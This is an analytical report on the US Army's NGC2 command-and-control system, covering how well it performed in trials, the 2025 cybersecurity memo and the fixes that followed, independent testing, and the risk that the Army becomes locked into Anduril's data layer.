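Geostationary satellites also add a delay. They are about 36,000 kilometres up, so a request and its reply take nearly half a second even at the speed of light. That wouldn't be noticeable in a position report, but an application that needs twenty of these exchanges one after another before it shows a page would take almost ten seconds. Low-orbit satellites, when available, largely avoid this delay.

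In Ivy Sting 5, the division had to work without satellite links. The trial suggests that a cut-off division in the Philippines could keep fighting with its own guns and drones, but it doesn't show that I Corps headquarters could still coordinate that division with another one in Japan.

Coordination of that kind is most of what a corps does. It divides long-range weapons, aircraft and supplies among its divisions and plans days ahead. The best-known results from the trials concern finding and hitting targets, but saving a few minutes on an artillery mission may matter less to a corps than knowing how many shells each division has, because a ship bringing more from Hawaii to the Philippines at 15 knots would take about two weeks. The 4th Infantry Division tried logistics software at Ivy Sting 4, but detailed results aren't public.

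Sharing data with allies adds another difficulty. The early 2026 evaluation found that the Army had integrated data with foreign partners, and allied forces took part in PC-C6. In the Pacific, I Corps may have to share different information with several countries at once. With three allies, there are eight combinations of who may see a given record. A mistake in those settings could expose a secret or leave an ally unaware of a friendly unit, which it might then fire on.

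Some of the faults at PC-C6 matter less for the first deliveries. A corps headquarters can keep its computers out of the desert sun, and its staff don't have to carry them uphill. The common map, which soldiers and commanders liked best, is also what a headquarters would use most. The trials are therefore reasonable grounds for installing the software in I Corps headquarters to see how it performs. They are much weaker grounds for equipping all of the corps's divisions, whose units would need radios and computers that work in heavy rain, salt air and thick forest.

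### What the two corps have received

The equipment that III Armored Corps began receiving in September includes portable satellite antennas, servers that process data in the field and tools that manage network traffic automatically, Lawrence reported. Army officials said it supports real-time data exchange even over poor connections, but gave no measurements from the corps.

The new contract is partly a test for I Corps, since Ceder described the expansion as a chance to see how well information flows over long distances and unreliable connections. When he reported on the rollout on 21 October, software deliveries had barely begun, and he gave no performance results. III Armored Corps can't provide such results yet either, because its first deliveries don't include the data layer.

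## Whether the system is secure

A corps headquarters that installs NGC2 also trusts it with the corps's secrets. On the legacy systems, someone who steals a supply clerk's login may learn how many shells a division has, but probably not where its guns are. On a shared data layer, the same login could reveal both unless the software limits what each user can see. An intruder might also alter the map, and Lattice would spread the false change to other nodes just as it would a real one.

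The number of devices adds to the danger. Suppose each of the 2,500 devices at Ivy Mass had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being captured in a given week. The chance of losing at least one that week would be 92% (1 − 0.999²⁵⁰⁰). With the 10,000 devices a corps might need, losing at least one would be almost certain. NGC2 therefore has to stay reasonably safe even when an enemy has one of its devices.

Keeping systems separate never fully protected them. Fortune (2016) reported that Pentagon testers thought weaknesses in WIN-T Increment 2 put the entire defence network at risk, because so many systems were interconnected. A shared layer has one advantage, provided its controls work, because the Army can set permissions and watch for intruders in one place instead of seventeen.

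Four terms come up repeatedly in the dispute over whether they do.

- Access control is the set of rules, enforced by software, that decides which users may see or change which data.
- Activity logging is the automatic recording of what users and programs do, so that investigators can trace misuse or an intrusion.
- Software vetting is the checking of a program for security flaws before the Army lets it run, and again when it changes.
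- An authority to operate is a senior official's formal decision that the remaining risk of running a system is acceptable.

### The memo of September 2025

On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer, signed a memo about the NGC2 prototype Anduril's team was building. The Army had announced the prototype agreement seven weeks earlier, and Ivy Sting 1 was ten days away. The memo became public on 1 October, when Breaking Defense published Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*.

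Chiulli was also the authorizing official for the prototype, according to *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk,' US Army memo* (Stone, 2025). The warning therefore came from the official who could grant or refuse the prototype's authority to operate.

His main complaints were that any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or job, that the system kept no log of what users did, and that the Army could not verify that the software itself was secure.

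These faults make each other worse. An unsafe application gives an intruder a way in, the lack of access control lets the intruder read everything, and without logs nobody can detect the intrusion or work out what the intruder took. Chiulli concluded that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk" because of how likely an adversary was to gain "persistent undetectable access".

GAO found that the Army had also classed both companies' prototypes as having low technical risk. That rating is compatible with Chiulli's, which concerned whether an enemy could get into Anduril's prototype. The Army had good reason to expect the prototype to function, because it was largely an expansion of earlier work.

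His most specific findings were about third-party applications, meaning those made by companies other than the platform's builders. The platform was hosting some that had not gone through an Army security assessment. One had 25 high-severity vulnerabilities in its code, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment.

Those three add up to over 600, but that total may overstate the risk because automated scans often flag code that an attacker could never reach. Until somebody assesses the results, nobody knows how many are serious. The 25 are more worrying because they already had a severity rating. The larger problem was that the applications were on the platform before anyone had finished assessing them.

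Chiulli blamed the way the Army was running the programme as well as the software. He saw a "rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight". Fixing the code would not address that complaint, because the same rush could introduce new flaws.

### The replies

Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, told Stone on 3 October, four weeks after the memo, that many of the fixes had taken only days or weeks. He thought only one application still had vulnerabilities. Fixes that quick are believable for access control and logging, which established software products usually include. Garciga had no obvious reason to protect Anduril, since his own office had raised the concerns, but he did have a reason to show that the office's process worked.

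Some accounts went further than Garciga did. *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks* (Collins, 2025) quotes him as saying only that the Army had helped to "put mitigations in place". A mitigation reduces a risk but may not remove the flaw. For example, an unsafe application can be kept away from the most sensitive data without being fixed.

dev.ua's *US Army finds critical cyber threats in Anduril and Palantir's NGC2* likewise reported officials as saying that they had fixed the problems immediately, and that Ivy Sting went ahead on 15 September "without delay". By Garciga's account, one application still had vulnerabilities more than two weeks later. Holding the exercise on time therefore doesn't show that the Army had fixed everything first.

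Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said it had already dealt with the concerns as part of normal development. In its statement, the company did not dispute that the memo was accurate when Chiulli signed it. Prototypes change quickly, and unfinished security in a seven-week-old prototype is not a scandal if the prototype holds no real secrets.

Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, said the company had "turned on all of the features that Lattice already had", according to Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time*. He said the initial prototype had left these features out and accused the leakers of knowing this. His explanation could well be right about access control and logging, but it can't fully answer the complaint about unsafe software, because turning on Lattice's features doesn't remove flaws from another company's code.

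Access control also requires people to decide who may see what, and to label the data so that the software can apply those decisions. Suppose a Philippine liaison officer should see friendly positions on one island but not the drone that found a target there. Attribute-based access control can make that distinction more easily than a rule based only on the officer's job, because it also uses information such as nationality, location and the label on each record.

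The Army was still working towards attribute-based control after Luckey's features were turned on. GovCIO Media's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2* reports that Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, who oversees the Army's networks, called it something "we really want to achieve" at an Army conference that October and asked how to tag and label the data. He was speaking about Army data generally, during a discussion of NGC2's security.

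A Palantir spokesperson said, "No vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform." Palantir's shares fell 7.5% on the day Stone's article appeared, so the company had a strong reason to separate its product from the rest of NGC2. The statement may be true, since the published findings about code concern third-party applications. But even if every component is secure, a system can still give every user access to everything if its builders configure it badly, which was Chiulli's first complaint.

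Michael Obadal, the Army's under secretary, said the matter had been "an easy conversation to pull the right people in" and that writing a memo was not how the Army would do business. A conversation may well get a flaw fixed sooner, but it leaves less for testers, auditors and Congress to check later, and the public knows about these problems only because of the memo.

All these replies concern a prototype that was less than three months into its contract, not the common data baseline that I Corps is getting. The memo and the replies are therefore both poor evidence of whether the system is secure today. A later version can undo a fix, and every new application brings code that nobody had examined in 2025.

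Chiulli seems to have kept some confidence in Anduril. When the Army announced the company's $20 billion enterprise contract in March 2026, it quoted him in support of such contracts. He praised them as a faster way to buy software, but his statement did not mention NGC2.

### Authorisations granted to Palantir

The clearest official approvals cover Palantir's part of the data layer. NGC2 relies on Palantir's Federal Cloud Service, which has been certified "High" since 19 November 2024, according to FedRAMP's *Palantir Federal Cloud Service*. FedRAMP is the US government's programme for assessing the security of cloud services, and High is its most demanding level.

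That certification was almost ten months old when Chiulli rated NGC2 a very high risk. The two judgements can both be correct because the certification covered only one component, and approving one component proves little about a system built from many.

In February 2026 the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the Pentagon's computing, extended its authorisation of Palantir's software to customers' own hardware, including small computers in vehicles. The agency had already approved the software for cloud use with sensitive unclassified data and secret data. Intelligence Community News' *Palantir earns DISA authorization for PFCS Forward* reproduces Palantir's announcement, in which the company calls the model "authorize once, use many".

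Under this model, a customer such as the Army inherits the security work already done on Palantir's software instead of repeating it at each site. This saves time, but the Army still has to authorise its own system, including Lattice and the other companies' applications. Garciga said in October 2025 that the Army might approve a "continuous authority to operate" for the Palantir cloud within a week, a kind of approval that lets a company release updates more quickly. It is unclear from public accounts whether the Army granted it, and the Army does not appear to have announced an authority to operate for the whole common data baseline.

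### Checks on applications

By PC-C6, the Army described a much stricter process. Welch said that every application goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before it enters the operational environment. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) also reported that security teams keep scanning software while it is in use, and that the Army had excluded companies that could not meet its security requirements.

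If the process works as Welch described, it resolves Chiulli's complaint about unassessed applications. Army leaders also told Axios that cybersecurity had shaped the platform from the beginning, but that is hard to reconcile with a prototype that hosted unassessed applications in September 2025. The Army more likely tightened its checks after the memo.

If each of the 40 applications in use at Ivy Mass releases an update every two weeks, the Army has to clear 20 updates a week, not counting products from the nine companies it hired in October 2026. Automated scans will have to do most of the checking. They are good at finding known kinds of coding error but much worse at detecting that a program gives the wrong people access or that someone has hidden a harmful function in it.

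Monitoring is supposed to catch what the scans miss. Lieutenant Colonel Ruben Rangel of the 4th Infantry Division told Axios that, during recent testing, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether an attacker had compromised it. This is the best public sign that the Army can now see some of what happens on the platform, which it could not in September 2025. Axios does not report what the investigators found, so the tools may have caught an intruder or reacted to a harmless fault.

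False alarms would cause problems in battle. Suppose a division has 160 edge computers running ten applications each, and each copy of an application causes one false alarm every 100 days. The tools would then quarantine 16 copies a day, some of them perhaps in the middle of an artillery mission. An enemy who learned what triggers the alarms could also set them off deliberately. Making the tools less sensitive would reduce false alarms but let more intruders through.

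### Logins and lost devices

Soldiers also have to be able to use the security measures in moving vehicles. An earlier version of the tablet software made them repeatedly type long, complex passwords while wearing combat gloves, Ellis told Axios. Commanders pressed the companies to let soldiers log in once, with other security checks running in the background. That was probably the right decision, because people tend to bypass security measures they can't use. But a tablet that stays logged in is easier for someone else to use if they pick it up, so its security depends heavily on the background checks, which Axios does not describe.

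Lost devices are harder to deal with when network links are down. When a unit reports a missing tablet, an administrator can cancel the tablet's access, but a node that is out of contact can't receive the cancellation. It also can't send its logs to headquarters, so an intrusion might go unseen until the link returns. The Army could make each login expire after a day. An enemy would then have at most a day to use a captured tablet, but a friendly battalion cut off for two days would lose access to its own map. I Corps, with its scattered units, will face this choice more often than the 4th Infantry Division did in Colorado.

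### Simulated attacks and independent testing

The Army has attacked the system in exercises, but the public knows little about how it held up. The 4th Infantry Division planned to bring in red teams, which play the enemy, at Ivy Sting 3 and 4. According to Breaking Defense's *What's next for Army's ambitious Next Gen C2 effort*, the teams were to check the division's electromagnetic signatures and whether an enemy could target it. A unit could pass this test of whether an enemy can find its headquarters by radio signals even if an intruder was reading its data.

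About five months after Chiulli's memo, the Army's test command still had important security work to do. According to GAO, the command evaluated Ivy Sting 4 but left a review of system vulnerabilities and a "survivability profile" against emerging threats for later events. The profile would presumably describe how well NGC2 keeps working under different kinds of attack.

Some of it may have happened since, during the simulated cyberattacks at Ivy Mass or the jamming at PC-C6, but the U.S. Army does not appear to have published results for either. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, told Axios that his command had assessed NGC2's cyber defences alongside its tests over the past year and passed the findings to the developers. Repeated assessment by a specialist command is more reassuring than a single inspection, but Eubank did not disclose the findings. It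 would be useful to know how long the division took to notice an intruder and how much the intruder could reach in the meantime.

The Pentagon office that criticised WIN-T, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), is outside the Army's control. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) has no entry for NGC2, although it has one for the Command Post Computing Environment, an older Army command system. The omission shows little about NGC2, because the report covers a year that ended on 30 September 2025, just after Ivy Sting 1. DOT&E also said it would try to use data from early versions of software that units already have in the field, so a later report might cover NGC2.

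In July 2024 DOT&E issued a report on two forms of cyber testing of the older system, the Command Post Computing Environment. In a cooperative assessment, testers work with the programme's staff to find as many weaknesses as they can. In an adversarial assessment, they act as an enemy and try to disrupt a unit that is using the system. NGC2 needs the same kind of testing, but no comparable report on it appears to be public. Both assessments would fit naturally into the operational-test plans that Congress required before wider fielding.

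There is little independent public evidence that NGC2 is secure. FedRAMP's register confirms one approval of Palantir's cloud, and GAO, which read the test command's report, confirms that evaluators had more vulnerability work to do in early 2026. The Army and the companies are the only sources for the repairs to access control and logging, the vetting of every application and the outcome of the simulated attacks. NGC2 is probably much safer than it was in September 2025, because the worst faults had well-known remedies and the Army has had more than a year to apply them. But nothing published comes close to showing whether it could keep out a capable state's hackers.

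The Army has good reason to keep the details secret, since a list of flaws would help an enemy. It could still disclose whether anyone has carried out an adversarial assessment of the common data baseline and, if so, who did it and when. DOT&E disclosed that much about the older system by listing the title and date of its 2024 report.

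## Whether the Army can still change suppliers

A serious security test might find a flaw that Anduril can't fix, Anduril might raise its prices, or a competitor might build something better. In any of these cases, the Army would need another company's data layer, or at least a believable threat to buy one. Until the summer of 2026, the Army's 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii was using a second data layer.

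### How two data layers became one

The Army deliberately started with two suppliers. Anduril's team built its layer from scratch with the 4th Infantry Division, while Lockheed Martin's team built a different one on C2 Fix, the interim equipment that the 25th Infantry Division already had, Breaking Defense reported. More than 80 companies had offered to lead the work in Hawaii or supply part of it. "This isn't the end of competition, this is the beginning," Welch said when the Army announced Lockheed Martin's agreement in September 2025.

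On 22 June 2026 the Army chose Anduril to lead a common data baseline for all units. Lockheed Martin remained the lead company for the 25th, but it now implements Anduril's layer there, tailors the applications and helps the division change how it fights. That day, Kramer, of Anduril, said his company had already begun moving the 25th to the new baseline and hoped to finish by the end of the year, according to DefenseScoop. Williams (2026) reported the same target for the Army in *Army aims to sync two divisions using next-gen C2 by year’s end*.

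Lockheed Martin's prototype agreement lasts at most 16 months, so it should end by about January 2027. If the conversion is on time, the only rival NGC2 data layer in any division will go out of use around the time its funding ends.

The U.S. Army said "ten months of feedback and data" from exercises with the two divisions had informed its choice. It does not appear to have published selection criteria, scores or prices. It isn't clear that the two companies were formally competing. Lawrence wrote that Anduril beat Lockheed Martin, but the Army and both companies had described their work as complementary. In a formal competition, the Army would normally have told the bidders beforehand how it would judge them.

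The trials could not have been a fair comparison of the software, because Anduril had a larger budget and supplied the whole technology stack, while Lockheed Martin had to use existing equipment. Anduril's software may have done better because it is better, or because the same team also chose the computers it ran on. The Army also made its choice a month before PC-C6, the hardest trial.

The Army has good reasons to use only one layer. Companies can build and test each application once. With a second layer, a full retest of the 40 applications at Ivy Mass would cover 80 combinations. A corps whose divisions used different layers would have to translate between their maps and might lose information. Soldiers who moved between those divisions would have to learn a new system.

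But with a single layer, one bad update can also affect every unit, and the Army has no division using a different layer to compare results with. Keeping Lockheed Martin's layer in the 25th would have cost about $20 million a year at the rate of the prototype agreement ($26 million over 16 months), or 12% of the cost of the base period for I Corps. That seems cheap for reducing those risks, although the translation and extra testing would have added to the price.

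The Army may once have considered something like this, since officials told GAO that they wanted all units to have the same data capabilities "even if they select different software solutions for different situations". They also said that using several vendors would let the Army revisit its choices, which is now harder to do for the data layer.

### The case that dependence is limited

Anduril is one of more than 60 companies that contribute to NGC2, and the Army contracts directly with many of the others. The nine that won application contracts in October are the three better-known companies named earlier and Air Space Intelligence Federal, Immersive Wisdom, LMI, Mente Systems, Stilman Advanced Strategies and AIR. Their one-year awards average $10.4 million. If one of their products disappoints, the Army can let that contract end and hire another company without asking Anduril.

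The Army can bring in new suppliers, even for the data layer, through its open call for proposals. It chooses among the offers during set "decision windows." GAO found that the Army can also add companies it hired through other competitions. The Army can decline the options that make up most of Anduril's contract.

Anduril told reporters that "no single company should control every element" of the Army's command-and-control stack. That is a modest promise, because a company could keep it while controlling the one layer on which everything else depends. In June, Anduril called the common data baseline "the software foundation on which the Army will scale NGC2", according to Defense Daily.

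The Pentagon has changed technology suppliers before, even on large projects. In 2018, Google withdrew from Project Maven, which used AI to help find targets, after thousands of its employees protested. Palantir quickly took over the work (Toh and Mullins 2026, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*). The Army later hired Microsoft to make augmented-reality headsets for soldiers, under a contract worth up to $22 billion. The Army spent about $1.5 billion without getting an effective prototype, and Anduril took over as lead contractor in 2025, according to the Brennan Center for Justice report *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub 2026).

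But both changes came early. Project Maven was about a year old when Google left, and soldiers weren't relying on the headsets in battle. A data layer that a corps uses every day would be much harder to give up.

### Why the shared layer is harder to replace

The Army can replace an application by connecting one new program to the data layer and retraining the people who use it. Replacing the data layer would mean reconnecting every application and data feed, which at the scale of the 2026 exercises is about 40 applications and more than 25 feeds. Engineers would also have to install new software on the edge computers, which would number 1,760 if each of the 11 divisions had as many as the 4th had at Ivy Mass. They would have to rebuild the converters for legacy systems and the rules on who may see what, and security officials would have to approve the result.

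The Army couldn't change suppliers quickly. During the change, it would have to run both the old and new layers or leave some units without a map. Switching also becomes harder as NGC2 succeeds, because each new division and application adds to the work.

A supplier can charge more when it would be expensive for the customer to switch. Suppose switching would cost the Army $500 million and the new layer would last five years. Anduril could then charge almost $100 million a year more than an equally good competitor, and the Army would still save money by staying. Fixed prices, if they apply to NGC2, would prevent this for work already priced. They would help much less with new features or when the contract comes up for renewal.

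Toh and Mullins argue more broadly against this kind of dependence, writing that the military mostly rents its AI technology and so has limited ability to control or oversee the software and data behind its decisions. Their main example is the Maven Smart System, a command-and-control platform that grew out of Project Maven. Taxpayers paid for its development, but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military. They want the government to rebuild its own ability to develop and maintain such systems, especially those that handle data. They accept that this would cost more at first and that the Pentagon would still buy commercial technology.

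Their account of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, an AI company, also weakens the claim that applications are easy to swap. In February 2026 the administration barred Anthropic from federal contracts after the company refused to loosen its limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In late October it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement, even though a language model looks like one of the easier parts to swap, since its input and output are both text.

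Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the dispute over Anthropic's limits on use showed that the military's rules and policies can't be "in the hands of one private company". There is no public sign of a similar disagreement with Anduril, but his reasoning applies to any supplier that the military can't quickly replace.

Raft, one of Anduril's partners, makes a similar argument in a sales brochure. *The High Cost of License Locked Software in DOD Procurement* calls pricing by licence "a fast trip to vendor lock-in" and says Raft sells its own platforms with government rights. Raft was advertising against competitors, so it had reason to exaggerate. But the Army does buy licences for NGC2, and licence renewals were among the Anduril purchases it wanted to combine in the enterprise contract.

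Lockheed Martin has not complained in public. It said in June that it would "continue to evaluate other opportunities within the NGC2 ecosystem", an unsurprising position for a company that still has work there. No member of Congress appears to have objected to the choice of a single data layer. Lawmakers have focused on cost, testing and fielding plans.

### Who controls the interfaces

How hard it would be to change suppliers depends heavily on two technical documents. An interface specification defines which messages a program can send to the data layer and what it gets back. A data model lists the things the layer can record, such as a track or a task, and the fields that describe each one.

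If the Army controls both, it could tell a new supplier to build a layer that accepts the same messages, and the artillery application would keep working with few changes. If Anduril controls them, a competitor might need Anduril's permission to copy them. Without that permission, every application maker would have to rewrite part of its product.

Outside companies can already learn a lot about how to connect. Anduril publishes documentation for Lattice, including the record format. The Army regularly posts NGC2 documents in an online repository for industry to support what it calls a "multi-vendor NGC2 ecosystem". In October, Brigadier General Shane Taylor, who manages the Army's battlefield network programmes, said the Army was also giving industry "a blueprint and reference point" for joining the system, Ceder reported.

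But being able to read a specification does not give the Army control over it. If Anduril changes a field in its next release, every application that uses the field has to change too. The Army has not said who approves such changes in the NGC2 version of Lattice, or who owns the specification and data model.

Companies can also have trouble getting their products to work together through an interface that both can read. In a Navy exercise off California, operators struggled to coordinate drone boats built by BlackSea Technologies and running Anduril's Lattice autonomy software. The Navy stopped the exercise for safety reasons. Toh and Ayoub attribute the trouble to a poor fit between the two contractors' software, and Anduril said it later fixed the problem. A new data layer would have to work with dozens of products.

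The Army could replace Anduril and still depend on Palantir, whose Foundry software is also part of the baseline. Foundry probably holds a great deal of old data that the Army would have to move, while Anduril's Lattice holds little. The Army could easily export a list of its howitzers, but it would take longer to rebuild, in another company's software, Foundry's links between those howitzers and other records.

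Cloud companies' fees for moving data out are probably a smaller obstacle. Pentagon officials told GAO that these fees had not been a primary cause of lock-in, which GAO describes as customers staying because moving costs too much.

### What rights the Army holds

In military contracting, "data rights" are rights to use technical information and software, not ownership of the position reports and other information soldiers enter into the system. Three levels of these rights matter here.

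- **Unlimited rights** let the government use, change and share the software for any purpose.
- **Government purpose rights** let it use the software itself and give it to other contractors, but only for government work.
- **A standard commercial licence** usually lets a customer run the software, but not see its source code or hand it to a competitor.

The Pentagon normally accepts a company's standard licence for commercial software unless it negotiates something better. Since the Army buys Lattice as a commercial product, it probably started from the third level. In a notice about its planned enterprise agreement, the Army promised "consistent Army data rights and open system design". It did not specify the rights, and it does not appear to have published the licence since.

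The prototype agreement may not have improved the Army's position. Toh and Ayoub warn that other transaction agreements give companies more freedom to keep the rights to technology the government paid them to develop. Anduril might therefore own features it built for the 4th Infantry Division with Army money. The terms of these agreements are negotiable, though, so the two sides could have agreed otherwise.

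Buying the widest rights may not be worth the price. Defense Acquisition Magazine (2026) points out that government purpose rights cover every federal agency, far more than a single programme usually needs, and that a company may ask a prohibitive price for them. In *The Right Balance*, the U.S. Army also acknowledges that the government wants to avoid paying for intellectual property it doesn't need.

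An article in War on the Rocks argues that the government should stop treating intellectual property and vendor lock-in as the same problem, because "one does not solve for the other". This is largely right for a data layer. If the Army controlled the interface, it could replace Lattice without seeing its code, whereas having the code would not end its dependence on Anduril if it had no engineers who understood it.

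The argument fails if Anduril goes out of business or stops supporting Lattice during a war, because somebody would then have to repair the existing software. The Army could prepare for that at a lower cost than buying full rights. For example, Anduril could leave its source code with a third party, which would release it only in an emergency, and the Army could secure the right to keep running installed copies until a replacement was ready. The Army has not said whether it has either arrangement.

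The Army will have less bargaining power later. In a review of weapon programmes, GAO found that some had become reliant on a single supplier because they lacked the necessary data rights, and had few remedies once the equipment was in long-term use. The comparison with software is imperfect because the review mostly covered equipment repairs, where the missing information may be a manufacturing process, but the problem of timing is the same.

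### Whether another company could run it

Lockheed Martin is probably best placed to take over. Its engineers are learning to install and adapt Anduril's layer in the 25th Infantry Division, and they might be able to keep an existing version running for a while. They would need the source code to fix a fault deep inside Lattice.

Lockheed Martin could also offer a replacement based on its team's own layer, and Raft, whose software that layer used, is still working on NGC2. This gives the Army a more realistic alternative than most customers have. But the alternative won't last indefinitely, because engineers move to other projects and unused software soon falls behind the applications it has to support.

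### The Navy's experience with Microsoft

There is no public estimate of what replacing the NGC2 data layer would cost. The Navy had a similar problem with a cloud system, and its records show how an organisation can hold a competition and still end up with one possible supplier.

In 2021 the Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), which buys and maintains the Navy's ships, held a competition for cloud services and hired a small business called G2OPs, which provided them through Microsoft's Azure cloud. Four years later NAVSEA needed a new contract and asked Amazon, Google and Oracle whether they could take over. All three said they couldn't support the whole system as it stood or in the time available. NAVSEA then gave Microsoft a three-year contract without competition, according to Washington Technology's *Navy awards Microsoft sole-source cloud contract, admits vendor lock-in risk* (2025).

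According to NAVSEA's *Justification & Approval for Federal Acquisition Regulation Subpart 16.5 Acquisitions*, the system's builders had used Microsoft's own tools throughout to store data, manage encryption keys and run applications. To move off these tools, the Navy would have had to rebuild the system "from the ground up", get new security approvals and pay for both versions in the meantime. NAVSEA expected this to take at least 36 months.

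| | Navy cloud | NGC2 data layer |
|---|---|---|
| How the Army or Navy chose | Competition for small businesses, 2021 | Two prototypes, then a choice without published criteria |
| What depends on it | Programs of 15 Navy organisations | About 40 applications at Ivy Mass, with more on order |
| Possible replacements | Amazon, Google and Oracle declined to take it over as it stood | Lockheed Martin's team has run another layer in one division |
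| Time needed to switch | At least 36 months | No public estimate |
| Cost of switching | Blacked out in the published document | No public estimate |

NAVSEA wrote the document to justify avoiding a competition, so it had a reason to make switching sound difficult, and its estimate of 36 months may be too high. The replies from the other cloud companies are more convincing, because those companies presumably wanted the business.

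The Navy was free to replace G2OPs, which held the contract, but doing so would have done little to reduce its dependence because everything ran on Microsoft's tools. Similarly, competition among NGC2's nine application makers does not create competition for the layer below them.

NGC2 is in a better position in some respects, because the Army knows about the risk at the start and has tried a second supplier's layer. But the Navy could have built a new cloud while its ships carried on as before, whereas the Army would have to change software on vehicles and soldiers' devices across the Pacific and retrain the people who use them.

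If changing suppliers also took the Army three years, and it spent the $360 million a year that the full ceiling of Anduril's contract allows, it would pay Anduril about $1.1 billion in that time, on top of the price of the new layer. This estimate is on the high side, because some of the money would equip new units, and the Army could stop doing that once it had decided to leave.

NAVSEA planned to make its programs easier to shift between clouds by moving towards open versions of containers, which package an application with everything it needs to run. It announced this only after it had run out of alternatives. The Army could take a similar step earlier by paying a few application makers to keep their products working on a second data layer.

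### When a change would cost least

The Army has promised to reassess its enterprise contract with Anduril every 18 to 24 months. It awarded the contract in March 2026, so the first review should come between September 2027 and March 2028. By then, if the fielding plan holds, I Corps and the 4th, 7th and 25th Infantry Divisions will be using Anduril's layer.

Driscoll told senators in May that equipping every division within five years wasn't good enough and that the Army should do it in "two or three". If he succeeds, the whole Army could depend on the layer by about the time of the second review. The Army will probably have more bargaining power before it exercises its first option with Anduril, while Lockheed Martin's engineers still remember how their own version worked.
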